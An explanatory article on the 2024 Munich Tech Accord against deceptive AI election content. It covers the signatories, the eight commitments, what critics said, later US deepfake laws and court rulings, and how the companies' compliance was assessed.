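# The 2024 Munich Tech Accord against Deceptive AI in Elections

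## What the accord says and who signed it

The "Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections" is a voluntary pledge by technology companies to limit realistic AI fakes aimed at voters. Twenty companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of heads of state, diplomats, and military and intelligence officials. Seven more organisations signed later that year. The pledge is also called the AI Elections Accord or the Munich Tech Accord.

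According to the AI Elections Accord's launch press release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), more than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote in 2024. Software that imitates a person's face or voice had become cheap. In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), the company's president, Brad Smith, described videos of himself giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, with matching voice and lip movements. Microsoft researchers had made them with off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time. Such videos are deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered recordings or pictures of real people saying or doing things they did not. Deepfakes had already reached voters, including phone calls that faked President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary and an audio clip in which a Slovak candidate appeared to plan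 to rig a vote.

### The signatories

More than half of the first twenty signatories make AI models or tools that generate media, among them Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI (maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion) and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. LinkedIn, Snap, TikTok and X run social platforms, as do Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Google (YouTube). McAfee and Trend Micro sell security software. Truepic makes camera software that certifies where a picture came from, Nota supplies AI tools to newsrooms, and Arm designs computer processors. X was a surprise, according to *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024), because an earlier announcement of the pact had not mentioned it and because its owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its moderation teams.

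For most of the seven later signatories, the surviving lists show only that they had signed by a certain date. Maeil Business Newspaper's *LG joins global front countering deepfake content* (2024) reported 23 signatories on 14 March, including LG AI Research, the Korean electronics group's laboratory. On 14 May Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to 26 signatories. The list in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024) adds the consumer-security firm Gen, the code-hosting site GitHub, the accounting-software company Intuit, the data-storage company NetApp and TrueMedia, a non-profit with a free deepfake detector. The last to join was the advertising-technology firm Zefr. Zefr's notice, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), is dated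 October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election on 5 November. Microsoft signed the accord and owns two other signatories, LinkedIn and GitHub, so the 27 signatures come from 25 separate owners.

GitHub joined the accord because developers use its site to build tools that make or detect synthetic media, according to its *2024 is the biggest global election year in history* (2024). The company is neither a social network nor a media generator.

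The best-known company that did not sign was Midjourney, whose image generator was among the most popular at the time. The final list of signatories in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* also omits the messaging service Telegram, the design-software company Canva and every telephone carrier. The conference convened the accord, and it supports the signatories and organises meetings but has no power over them.

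### What counts as deceptive content

The commitments all depend on one defined term, Deceptive AI Election Content. The full text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), defines it as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that either deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and "other key stakeholders in a democratic election", or give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

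That list of media does not include written text. The word "convincing" excludes crude or plainly comic fakes. The focus on key people also excludes a good deal. For example, an AI picture of burning ballot boxes that shows nobody recognisable and makes no claim about voting procedure does not clearly qualify, however many people believe it. The accord does not define "key stakeholders", so each company has to decide whether the term covers a candidate's spouse or a polling-station volunteer.

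Disclosure also matters, because the signatories see the danger in the "intentional and undisclosed" making and spreading of such content. Before Indonesia's election in February 2024, a party leader posted a video on X that cloned the face and voice of the dead dictator Suharto, and said that AI had made it. Critics still objected to the video, but it is hard to call a labelled clone deceptive in the accord's sense.

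A separate clause limits the accord to content that people create with a signatory's "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms or open foundational models", or distribute on its large social or publishing platforms. This excludes research models and demos, as well as products meant mainly for other businesses. The day before the launch, OpenAI presented Sora, a tool that turns a text prompt into a realistic video of up to a minute, as Bond (2024) noted in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*. Sora was still a small research preview in September, so on a plain reading the accord did not apply to it. The business exemption also leaves a gap, because no clause requires a company that sells a voice model mainly to other firms to pass any safeguard on to a customer who builds a public app with it. In his letter of May 2024, Warner asked whether licence terms oblige such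 customers to label what they produce.

Two further phrases give signatories leeway. They manage the risks "in line with their own policies and practices", and the press release limits the commitments to those "relevant for services each company provides". The second limit is sensible, since a company like Arm has no posts to moderate, but it means the 27 signatories did not all take on the same eight commitments.

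### The tools behind the commitments

Much of the accord concerns ways of telling where a file came from. A provenance signal is information attached to a file that shows its origin and whether AI made or changed it. The main industry standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe co-founded. When a compatible program creates or edits an image, it adds a record of the tool, the time and any use of AI to the file's metadata, then signs the record cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. Users see this record through a label called Content Credentials. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), Adobe compares Content Credentials to a nutrition label, and LinkedIn describes a small "Cr" icon that members can click for an image's history.

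Microsoft conceded on the day of the launch that metadata is easy to strip from a file. One remedy is a watermark, a visible or hidden mark in the picture or sound, such as Google's SynthID. Another is a fingerprint, a short code that a company computes from an image and stores so it can later match copies against its database. If no signal survives, a platform can use a classifier, software that estimates from the media alone whether AI made them. Some classifiers recognise only their maker's own output. ElevenLabs' public classifier, for example, estimates only whether an audio clip came from an ElevenLabs tool.

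Credentials and watermarks work only if the maker of the AI tool adds them, and someone who runs an open model on a home computer can usually leave them out. A missing label therefore doesn't show whether content is real or AI-generated. The signatories acknowledge in the accord that no combination of these methods can "fully mitigate risks".

### Seven goals and eight commitments

The seven goals are prevention, provenance, detection, "responsive protection" (quick and proportionate reactions to incidents), evaluation, public awareness and resilience. The signatories use "evaluation" to mean learning together from how they dealt with deceptive content, and none of the eight commitments that follow directly addresses this goal. The commitments differ considerably in strength, as their verbs show.

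1. Technology. The opening words, "developing and implementing technology", are firm, but the three sub-points are softer. Companies are "supporting the development" of ways to identify AI images or certify genuine ones, "continuing to invest" in provenance, and "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic AI output. A company that was still working toward labels on 31 December 2024 had kept its word. When Warner (2026) asked companies for new promises before the US midterms, the verb was simply "attach".

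2. Model assessment. "Assessing" is a plain verb, and a company with a model in scope has to examine how people might abuse it to make such content. It need not publish the result or hold back a model that does badly.

3. Detection. Platforms are "seeking to detect" content that is intended for the public and could pass as real. What this "might include" is detection software, reading other companies' provenance signals, moderation services, a way for uploaders to declare AI use, or a way for the public to report fakes. An honest attempt is enough, and private messages are outside it.

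4. Response. Platforms are "seeking to appropriately address" what they detect, consistently with free expression and safety. The examples are publishing a policy and adding context so that viewers know AI was involved. Platforms also undertake to pay attention to context and to safeguard satire, art, documentary, education and political expression. "Seeking" and "appropriately" both leave the judgement to the company.

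5. Cooperation. "Sharing best practices" is a definite act. For detection tools and technical signals about particular fakes, companies are only "exploring pathways to share". The weaker half is arguably the more useful one, because a fake that one platform has caught can turn up on another within minutes.

6. Transparency. "Providing transparency to the public" is direct. The suggested means are publishing policies, giving updates on provenance research and informing people about other actions. None of them calls for figures, such as how many fakes a platform found or how fast it acted.

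7. Outside expertise. Companies are "continuing to engage" with civil society groups and academics through established channels or events. A firm that already held such meetings had nothing new to do.

8. Public awareness. "Supporting efforts" can mean an education campaign, a feature that gives users context, an open-source tool, or help for another organisation that does this work.

The Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, assessed the companies in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It sorted the accord's language into binding phrases ("by sharing best practices") and non-binding ones ("this might include", "for instance"), and held companies to a stricter standard on the binding ones. The distinction is useful for grading, but nobody can enforce even the phrases classed as binding.

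The accord does not require companies to ban or remove deepfakes. The Brennan Center (2024) at first described the pledges as including the removal of deceptive content when needed, but the text contains no such promise. A platform can address a fake by deleting it or, on most readings, by labeling it and leaving it up. Microsoft went further. On launch day, Smith promised that Microsoft would remove and ban such content from LinkedIn, its gaming network and other relevant services, and would set up an appeals process for users who thought a removal was mistaken. This promise did not commit the other signatories.

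The accord contains no metrics, outside audit, reporting deadline or penalty for inaction, and no procedure for expelling a signatory. When Senator Warner wanted answers from the companies in May 2024, he had to set a ten-day deadline and rely on their goodwill. The commitments ran only "through 2024", so they had lapsed by the time Germany, the host country, elected a new parliament in February 2025.

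### Five cases

Suppose someone clones a candidate's voice and posts the recording on Facebook a week before an election. This case fits the accord best because the recording is convincing AI-generated audio of a candidate on a large public platform. Meta, as a signatory, should be seeking to detect it and address it appropriately. If another signatory makes the voice tool and offers it to the public, that company should have assessed the tool for this kind of abuse and been working toward machine-readable marks in its output. If the tool's maker did not sign the accord, only Meta's commitments apply.

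If the forger plays the same recording to voters over the telephone, it still meets the definition, but only the toolmaker's duties apply. Commitments 3 and 4 concern content on "our online distribution platforms", and a phone network is not one. Metadata would not help the person who answers, since a call transmits sound and no file. This is roughly what happened with the fake Biden call. Researchers believed the voice was made with technology from ElevenLabs, which signed the accord a few weeks later. The law did more here than the accord could, because the US Federal Communications Commission had confirmed shortly before the accord's launch that AI-generated voices in robocalls are illegal.

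The accord does not cover text, so an AI-written news article that falsely reports a candidate's arrest falls outside it. If the article included a fabricated photograph of the arrest, the accord would cover only the photograph. A platform may still act against the article under its other rules. Meta, for instance, already removed false claims about voting dates and methods, whether or not AI had written them.

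The accord does not cover a chatbot that types the wrong polling date, because its definition leaves out text, even though it includes false information about when to vote. A chatbot that speaks the wrong date is a less clear case, since its output is AI-generated audio. The word "deceptively" applies only to the part of the definition about faking people, so read literally, the definition would include a voice assistant's innocent mistake. The signatories probably did not intend this, because elsewhere they write of "intentional" generation and "deliberately" deceptive content. Some signatories acted on chatbots anyway. By September 2024, Google had restricted election-related answers in many of its AI products, and OpenAI was working with election officials to direct ChatGPT users to official websites.

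The last case is a cheapfake, misleading media made with ordinary editing or a false caption. For example, someone might circulate a genuine ten-year-old video of ballot fraud in another country as footage of yesterday's vote. No AI is involved, so the commitments to detect and respond do not apply. The signatories acknowledge in the accord that cheapfakes can serve the same purposes as deepfakes, but say no more about them. Provenance data could still help somewhat. *What is Media Provenance?*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, gives recycled footage like this as an example of what signed metadata can expose, provided that the original publisher signed the video and the platform displays the record.

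## What supporters, critics and sceptics said about a voluntary pledge

### The case for a pledge

The companies' main argument was that none of them could deal with the problem alone. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson that "no one tech company, no one government, no one civil society organization" could. The maker of a voice-cloning tool and the platforms where a cloned clip spreads each see only part of the problem. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, therefore thought it significant that toolmakers such as OpenAI had joined platforms such as Meta and TikTok, according to Governing (2024), a magazine about state and local government. The two groups could now warn each other about new risks and ways round their safeguards.

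The hosts and several politicians welcomed the accord in statements published by the Munich Security Conference (2024). Its chairman, Christoph Heusgen, called the accord "a crucial step in advancing election integrity". Senator Warner, who later pressed the companies for answers, said he had heard a willingness to work on provenance and watermarking so that voters could recognise deepfakes. Věra Jourová of the European Commission was more guarded and treated the pledge as a supplement to regulation. She promised to support the voluntary work but also to "insist on full compliance with all the laws".

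An outsider, the Brussels think tank Bruegel, made the argument from timing most clearly. Its *Tech firms’ promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024) called the complaints that the accord was vague and had no enforcement mechanism "valid, but also beside the point", because nobody had a complete solution and even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's elections. Bruegel expected companies with large moderation teams to step up what they already did. It thought the others could build little in the time left, but could at least share best practice, be open about their methods and talk to outside groups.

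That argument fits some legislatures better than others. Bond reported that bills in Congress to ban deceptive election deepfakes had made little progress by the time the accord launched. California passed a law in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it on 2 October, five weeks before the presidential election. Minnesota, however, had banned some election deepfakes in May 2023, before the companies met in Munich.

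Supporters also saw an advantage in loose wording. Clegg said that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord should not be a "straitjacket". O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness had probably helped attract such different companies. Adobe promotes provenance labels, while X's owner calls himself a free-speech absolutist. After signing the pledge, X sued to overturn binding deepfake laws in California and Minnesota, which fits this explanation. But Midjourney did not sign, even with such loose wording.

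The companies also had a commercial motive. Google's Kent Walker said they could not let digital abuse threaten "AI's generational opportunity". Orey accepted that they had a "vested interest" in keeping their tools from undermining elections. This motive is a reason to expect some effort even without a law, but a company that wants to avoid scandal has less reason to publish figures on how often people misuse its products.

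### The critics' charges

The media-policy group Free Press objected to the accord because of the companies' past conduct. "Voluntary promises like the one announced today simply aren't good enough," its senior counsel, Nora Benavidez, said in the group's *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024). Free Press had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023, including rules against false claims about the 2020 US election. Over the same period, the three companies had laid off more than 40,000 people across all departments, with significant cuts among moderators. Benavidez said technology alone could not solve the problem and wanted human reviewers who knew the local language and context.

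The text supports this criticism. It contains no promise about staff, and its only mention of languages is about how AI can help teams work across many of them.

The Brennan Center (2024) called the commitments "entirely unenforceable" and objected mainly to the lack of progress reports and benchmarks. About half the signatories had made the same or similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, and without reports nobody could judge how well they had kept them. The Brennan Center asked for monthly figures on removals, blocked users, moderators and spending, along with the results of each company's risk assessments. Companies received favourable publicity when they signed, before they had done anything, and the public had no agreed way to tell afterwards whether they deserved it. The Brennan Center asked whether the pledge would prove to be more than "PR window-dressing",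 but thought the accord "could make a real difference" if the companies followed through robustly, a view close to Bruegel's.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2024) was happy to see companies police themselves but said "it's not enough". Its executive vice president, Lisa Gilbert, wanted them to hold back risky technology, especially text-to-video tools, until adequate safeguards existed. The accord does not require this, and it did not cover Sora, OpenAI's new text-to-video tool. The advocacy group Accountable Tech (2024) objected to the delay. "We needed labels on AI content yesterday," said its director, Nicole Gill. That objection is also fair, because the accord sets no deadline for labels.

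Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Governing that bad actors could use unsecured open-source AI systems to interfere in elections, and said "the commitments by these companies cannot prevent that". His point holds because once Meta or Stability AI has released a model for anyone to download, it cannot see what people make with the copies. But the magazine was wrong to add, apparently paraphrasing him, that the accord does not mention such systems. The scope clause in the text that the Munich Security Conference published includes content made with signatories' "open foundational models".

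The first twenty signatories were all companies. They promise opportunities to hear views from civil society, academia and all political parties in the preamble, and continued consultation with outside groups in the seventh commitment. The accord therefore gives these groups an advisory role, but no right to inspect what a company does and no part in judging the result.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a former Facebook data scientist, called the accord a "positive step" but wanted platforms to stop building recommendation systems that put engagement above everything else. The accord does not address those systems, so a platform could keep all its promises on labelling and still recommend a misleading post to millions of people.

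### The sceptics' doubt

A third group doubted that AI fakes were the main danger to elections. Noah Praetz, president of The Elections Group, which advises election officials, told Governing that the information environment was already a "dumpster fire". Praetz thought AI could make it worse, but was not sure that restricting AI would leave voters less angry or confused. The signatories partly conceded this point in the accord, which lists cheapfakes and cyberattacks on campaigns as continuing threats.

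Two years later the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, made the claim more firmly, writing that AI's effects in 2024 had been "far less than originally feared" and that a meaningful effect on results was unlikely. An expert witness in a challenge to Hawaii's deepfake law made a related argument, saying that written falsehoods share the traits that worry people about deepfakes and are equally convincing, memorable and quick to spread.

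If the sceptics are right, stricter wording would not have fixed the accord, because it would still have addressed a lesser problem. The same doubt applies to laws that single out deepfakes.

### Binding laws in court

Enforceable laws are the obvious alternative to a voluntary pledge. R Street counted five US states with laws on election deepfakes in 2023 and 26 in early 2026. By October 2026, about 31 states had such laws, and at least 28 of those states required disclosure of AI-generated content, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). Congress had still not set a national standard.

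Most of these laws apply to the people who make or spread a fake. They put few duties on the company that supplied the tool or the platform, so they are a poor substitute for much of the accord. California's AB 2655 was an exception, since it would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported in the 120 days before an election. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 in a case brought by X, the video platform Rumble and others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. Legal Newsline reported that Mendez did not decide the free-speech question and that the ruling covered only X and Rumble. California appealed to the federal appeals court for the western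 states, where Kurtzberg, Abrams and Rozbruch defended X's victory in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*.

Mendez did decide the free-speech question for a companion law, AB 2839, which applied to people who make and share deceptive election media. Because the law restricted political speech based on its content, California had to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez accepted the interest, citing the fake Biden calls as a real example of the harm, but found fault with the means. The law punished fakes likely to hurt a candidate but did not cover flattering ones, and it let almost anyone who received a fake sue. Parodists had to add a label so large that it would often have filled the screen, which Mendez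 said "would kill the joke". At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the parody of Kamala Harris that had started the case.

The order contains suggestions for a narrower law. California could, for example, forbid only demonstrable falsehoods about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or allow only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. The first suggestion closely matches the second half of the accord's definition of deceptive content. US legislators have had trouble regulating what the first half covers, which is fakes of candidates and officials. A private pledge can cover more of these fakes because the First Amendment limits governments, not companies. This is a better argument for a voluntary accord in the United States than most of those its supporters gave in Munich. Facebook, for example, can remove a fake of a candidate under its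 own rules even where a state cannot punish the person who posted it.

Other courts have reasoned much as Mendez did. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which made it unlawful to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Park objected that "risk" of harm was too speculative and vague as a test, and preferred fact-checking and public education. The state's own expert agreed that media literacy helps people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly to its cost. The signatories had promised this kind of education in the accord's eighth commitment.

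A Montana law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The political committee Accountability in State Government had altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, for instance by adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator, which opened an investigation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The committee sued. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that on 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, allowing them to run the ads they planned for the general election. The ruling suggests that states cannot avoid the constitutional problem simply by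 requiring labels instead of banning such ads.

These defeats were narrow. Watters's order protects only the two plaintiffs, and Mendez's order on AB 2839 protects only the three who sued. Minnesota's ban remains in force. It covers deepfakes spread without the depicted person's consent in the 90 days before an election (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). An appeals court refused to suspend it in February 2026, chiefly because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). That ruling leaves open whether the ban is constitutional.

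X has fared worse in court in Minnesota than in California. A judge found that it lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim because it had not shown that it was likely to break the state's law by knowingly spreading deepfakes to influence an election. In its court papers, X described its role as "uninvolved, backseat", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. That description is hard to reconcile with X's pledge in the accord to look for deceptive content and address it.

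### Labelling laws

Two newer laws regulate AI tools directly and come closer to the accord's first commitment. California's AI Transparency Act requires makers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden provenance data in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. Legislators delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users the provenance data they find.

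Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the rules are lighter for obvious satire and art. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both requirements, but the European Commission later proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

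Neither law is specific to election speech. Both impose a duty in place of the accord's "working toward" language, but that duty came two and a half years after Munich, which supports Bruegel's point about timing.

### Whether state laws changed campaigns

A law that survives in court may still have little effect. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) looked for an effect in a dataset of 12,977 US candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025 for offices from mayor to US senator. They gathered text and images from campaign websites, X accounts and emails. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples as AI-generated, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 6.1% of about 104,600 images.

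AI content rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and for both chambers of state legislatures. Challengers used more of it than incumbents. Campaigns almost never disclosed it. The researchers found one website that acknowledged AI, and they found no label from the candidate or the platform on the 505 X posts with flagged images that they examined. They did not judge whether the posts were deceptive, so a missing label did not necessarily breach any law or the accord.

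The image detector flagged 6.1% of the candidates' images, but that figure is uncertain. The researchers tested the detector on 340 pictures, half of which an earlier study had labelled as AI-generated, and it agreed with that study's labels 78.3% of the time. False alarms made up 5.2% of the whole test, so the detector wrongly flagged about one in ten of the pictures labelled as real, a higher rate than it flagged among the candidates' images. The true share could therefore be well below or above 6.1%. The trend over time is more informative than the level, provided the error rate stayed steady.

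The results on state laws are mixed. The main comparison tests whether a state's candidates used less AI content once its law was in force, allowing for differences between states and between years. There was no measurable difference across all offices. Candidates in federal races used modestly less, while those in state and municipal races showed no clear change. In a second model, built to compare types of candidate, AI content was about 6% higher under disclosure laws and 15% higher under bans, perhaps because states where campaigns already used more AI were quicker to legislate. Gueorguieva and her colleagues caution that the differences in the main comparison are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

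The study also counts different content from what the laws forbid. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, often only in the last one to four months before an election. The study counts everything the tools can detect, including a policy page that a chatbot drafted and the candidate endorses. It also leaves out video, which excludes most of the deepfakes that legislators had in mind. The figures could therefore be the same whether a law stopped every deceptive deepfake in a state or none of them.

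Supporters and critics of the accord disagree about whether the companies would keep their promises without being forced to. The sceptics' case depends on whether deceptive AI content affected the 2024 elections enough for the companies' compliance to matter.

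## Whether the companies did what they promised

### What the companies reported

In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner became the first to ask the signatories for an account, sending them nine questions that his office published. He asked, for example, how many people had engaged with the companies' education campaigns, how victims of impersonation could report a fake, and whether platforms would join a common database of content that broke their rules.

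Twenty companies replied, according to *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), published by Sen. Mark Warner's office. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not. LinkedIn and GitHub appear on neither list, presumably because their owner, Microsoft, answered for them.

OpenAI's reply was one of the more specific. Makanju (2024), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI had added C2PA metadata to pictures from its image generator, DALL·E 3, and that ChatGPT now sent Americans who asked where to vote to CanIVote.org, a site backed by state election officials. Makanju also admitted that OpenAI's new image classifier, which could tell DALL·E 3 pictures from non-AI images, was less reliable at telling them from the output of other AI models. Makanju gave no engagement figures and did not say whether firms that build products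 on OpenAI's models must label what those products make.

On 7 August 2024, Warner accepted that many companies had clear policies and tested their models before release, but he saw "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". Few had given victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and he found little sustained work with local media and election officials. With the presidential election less than 100 days away, he was "deeply concerned" that the companies had no robust, standardised way to share information about fakes. This gap was serious but hardly a breach of the accord, because the companies had promised only to explore ways of sharing such information.

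In September 2024 the AI Elections Accord published progress updates from 14 signatories on its website. Nota, which had not answered Warner, was among them. Some of the measures were concrete enough for an outsider to check:

- OpenAI said that all images created or edited with DALL·E 3, in ChatGPT or through its developer interface, now carried C2PA metadata.
- TikTok had begun in May to read Content Credentials on uploaded images and videos and to label AI-generated ones.
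- Microsoft had opened a portal where candidates, campaigns and election authorities could report fakes of themselves. It had also held more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries.
- YouTube required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, and put a more prominent label on election videos.

Other entries had little to do with the accord. LG AI Research described ChatEXAONE, an office assistant for LG group employees, and argued that the assistant supported trust in elections by citing its sources.

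Several companies also listed measures they had begun before the accord. Meta had required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads since January 2024, and TikTok had offered its creators a labelling tool since 2023. These measures count as keeping the promise, since the accord includes "continuing" some kinds of work, but they are poor evidence that it changed anything. Meta even reported a change that made some labels less visible. From September, it would move the "AI info" label into the post's menu if AI had only edited a picture or video.

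None of the 14 companies said in its update how many deceptive election fakes it had found, labelled or removed. Microsoft said its awareness campaigns had reached more than 350 million people outside the United States.

### How the Brennan Center scored the reports

In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for further information, and twelve replied. It then graded everything the companies had submitted during the year and published the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

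The researchers compared each company's statements with the eight commitments on three reporting occasions: Warner's letter, the progress updates and the researchers' own request. They rated a commitment "met" if the company described specific actions that covered most of the examples in the accord, "partially met" if its claims were vague or incomplete, and "not met" if it skipped the commitment or sent no report. Each company's composite score used its best rating on each commitment across the three occasions.

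The assessment excused companies from commitments that did not fit their business, so Arm was exempt from four of the eight. It also excluded opportunities that a signatory could not have used. For example, Senator Warner's office never contacted Zefr, and TrueMedia closed in January 2025.

The Brennan Center counted a failure to reply to it as "not met" throughout its composite ratings. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for example, answered Warner and sent a progress update but did not reply to the Brennan Center.

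| Commitment | Reply to Warner | Progress update | Reply to Brennan Center | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Partial | Not met | Not met | Partial |
| 2. Model assessment | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| 3. Detection | Met | Partial | Not met | Met |
| 4. Response | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| 5. Cooperation | Partial | Not met | Not met | Partial |
| 6. Transparency | Partial | Met | Not met | Met |
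| 7. Outside expertise | Partial | Partial | Not met | Partial |
| 8. Public awareness | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Anthropic told Warner that it was sharing updates about its election work with policymakers and civil society groups. The Brennan Center rated its transparency commitment as partial because the company did not explain what it shared or whether the public could see it. In its September update, Anthropic reported that it had published quantitative evaluations in June, and the Brennan Center raised the rating to "met". Anthropic never mentioned public education, so that commitment stayed at "not met".

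The Brennan Center's researchers were generous about what counted as an assessment of the risk of deceptive election content. They accepted Anthropic's tests of whether Claude would, for example, write disinformation or help profile voters, even though Claude produced text, which the accord's definition leaves out.

Of all the signatories, 85% gave Warner some information. That matches 22 of the 26 companies he wrote to, if Microsoft's reply also counts for LinkedIn and GitHub. By the Brennan Center's count, fewer than half reported on each of the other two occasions, although the accord's website has 14 updates, just over half of the 27 signatories. Companies that reported addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

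These scores are based on what companies wrote about themselves. The Brennan Center accepted every claim in good faith and verified none. On public education, Google's reply to Warner listed election information panels and €25 million in funding, and the Brennan Center rated the commitment as met. In September, Google wrote only a general sentence about supporting media literacy, and the rating fell to "partially met". The lower rating probably reflects the shorter description rather than a drop in activity.

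For the same reason, most "not met" ratings (65.5%) reflect missing reports. Adobe, which makes the Firefly image generator, scored "not met" on model assessment because it never mentioned assessing its models for election risks, though it may have done so. X did reply to Warner, but told him only that its "safety teams remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform". It named no mechanism, so readers can't tell whether it had a working system.

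A company's silence counts more heavily against it on the sixth commitment, transparency to the public. It might have published its policies elsewhere without pointing the Brennan Center to them, but if it passed up three invitations to describe its work, its claim to have been transparent is weak.

### Tests by outsiders, and the case of X

Outside researchers could test the companies' products but not inspect their internal work. *Fake Image Factories*, published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in March 2024, tested Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio with the same 40 prompts about the US presidential election. In 41% of the 160 runs, the tools produced images that the researchers classed as election disinformation.

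Midjourney, which had not signed the accord, did worst, failing in 65% of its runs. If each tool had 40 runs, the three signatories' tools together failed in about a third of theirs.

The test came out within weeks of the accord's launch, so its result is better read as a baseline than as a rate of broken promises. The accord also does not oblige an image generator to refuse a request. One successful prompt, for an image of President Biden sick in hospital, fits the accord's definition of deceptive content well, but another, for boxes of ballots in a dumpster, does not clearly fit. The more awkward finding for OpenAI and Microsoft is that both already had rules against election disinformation and did not enforce them consistently. The accord relies heavily on companies' own policies, so weak enforcement of those policies weakens the accord too.

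The evidence against X is stronger, because it concerns a fake that actually circulated during the campaign. In July 2024 Elon Musk, who owned the company, reposted a campaign-style video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own candidacy. The video's maker had labelled it a parody, but Musk's post did not include that label. X left the video up, and had a reason to, since the accord protects satire. But X could easily have added a note that AI was involved, as the accord suggests.

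The following month, X's paying users got an image generator in the Grok chatbot and soon used it to make realistic pictures of the candidates. Grok's maker, Musk's AI company xAI, had not signed the accord, but X had, and X offered the tool to its users and hosted the pictures. Broadband Breakfast reported that Warner and Senator Amy Klobuchar wrote to platforms before the election about deepfakes of Harris and Donald Trump that had reached millions, and urged them to strengthen content moderation.

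At least one complaint about X that summer fell outside the accord. *Chatbots spread false information* (Tisler and Clapman, 2024) described a chatbot's false claim, which reached users on X, that Harris could not take over the top of the Democratic ticket. The accord did not cover the claim because the chatbot produced it as text.

Many signatories had reported progress on their promise to label AI content, and two tests in 2025 checked whether platforms did so. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was not real. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on large platforms and found labels on about 30% of them. The accord had expired by then, so neither test can prove a breach, but the results suggest that joining a standards body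 and adding metadata, which took up much of the 2024 updates, had produced few labels that users could see.

### After the accord expired

Warner wrote in May 2024 that the accord's impact would depend on the "efficacy – and durability" of the companies' measures. In its September 2024 update, Meta cited its "robust network of third-party fact checking partners", whose ratings pushed faked content lower in users' feeds. In January 2025, days after the accord's commitments lapsed, Meta announced that it would end the fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users.

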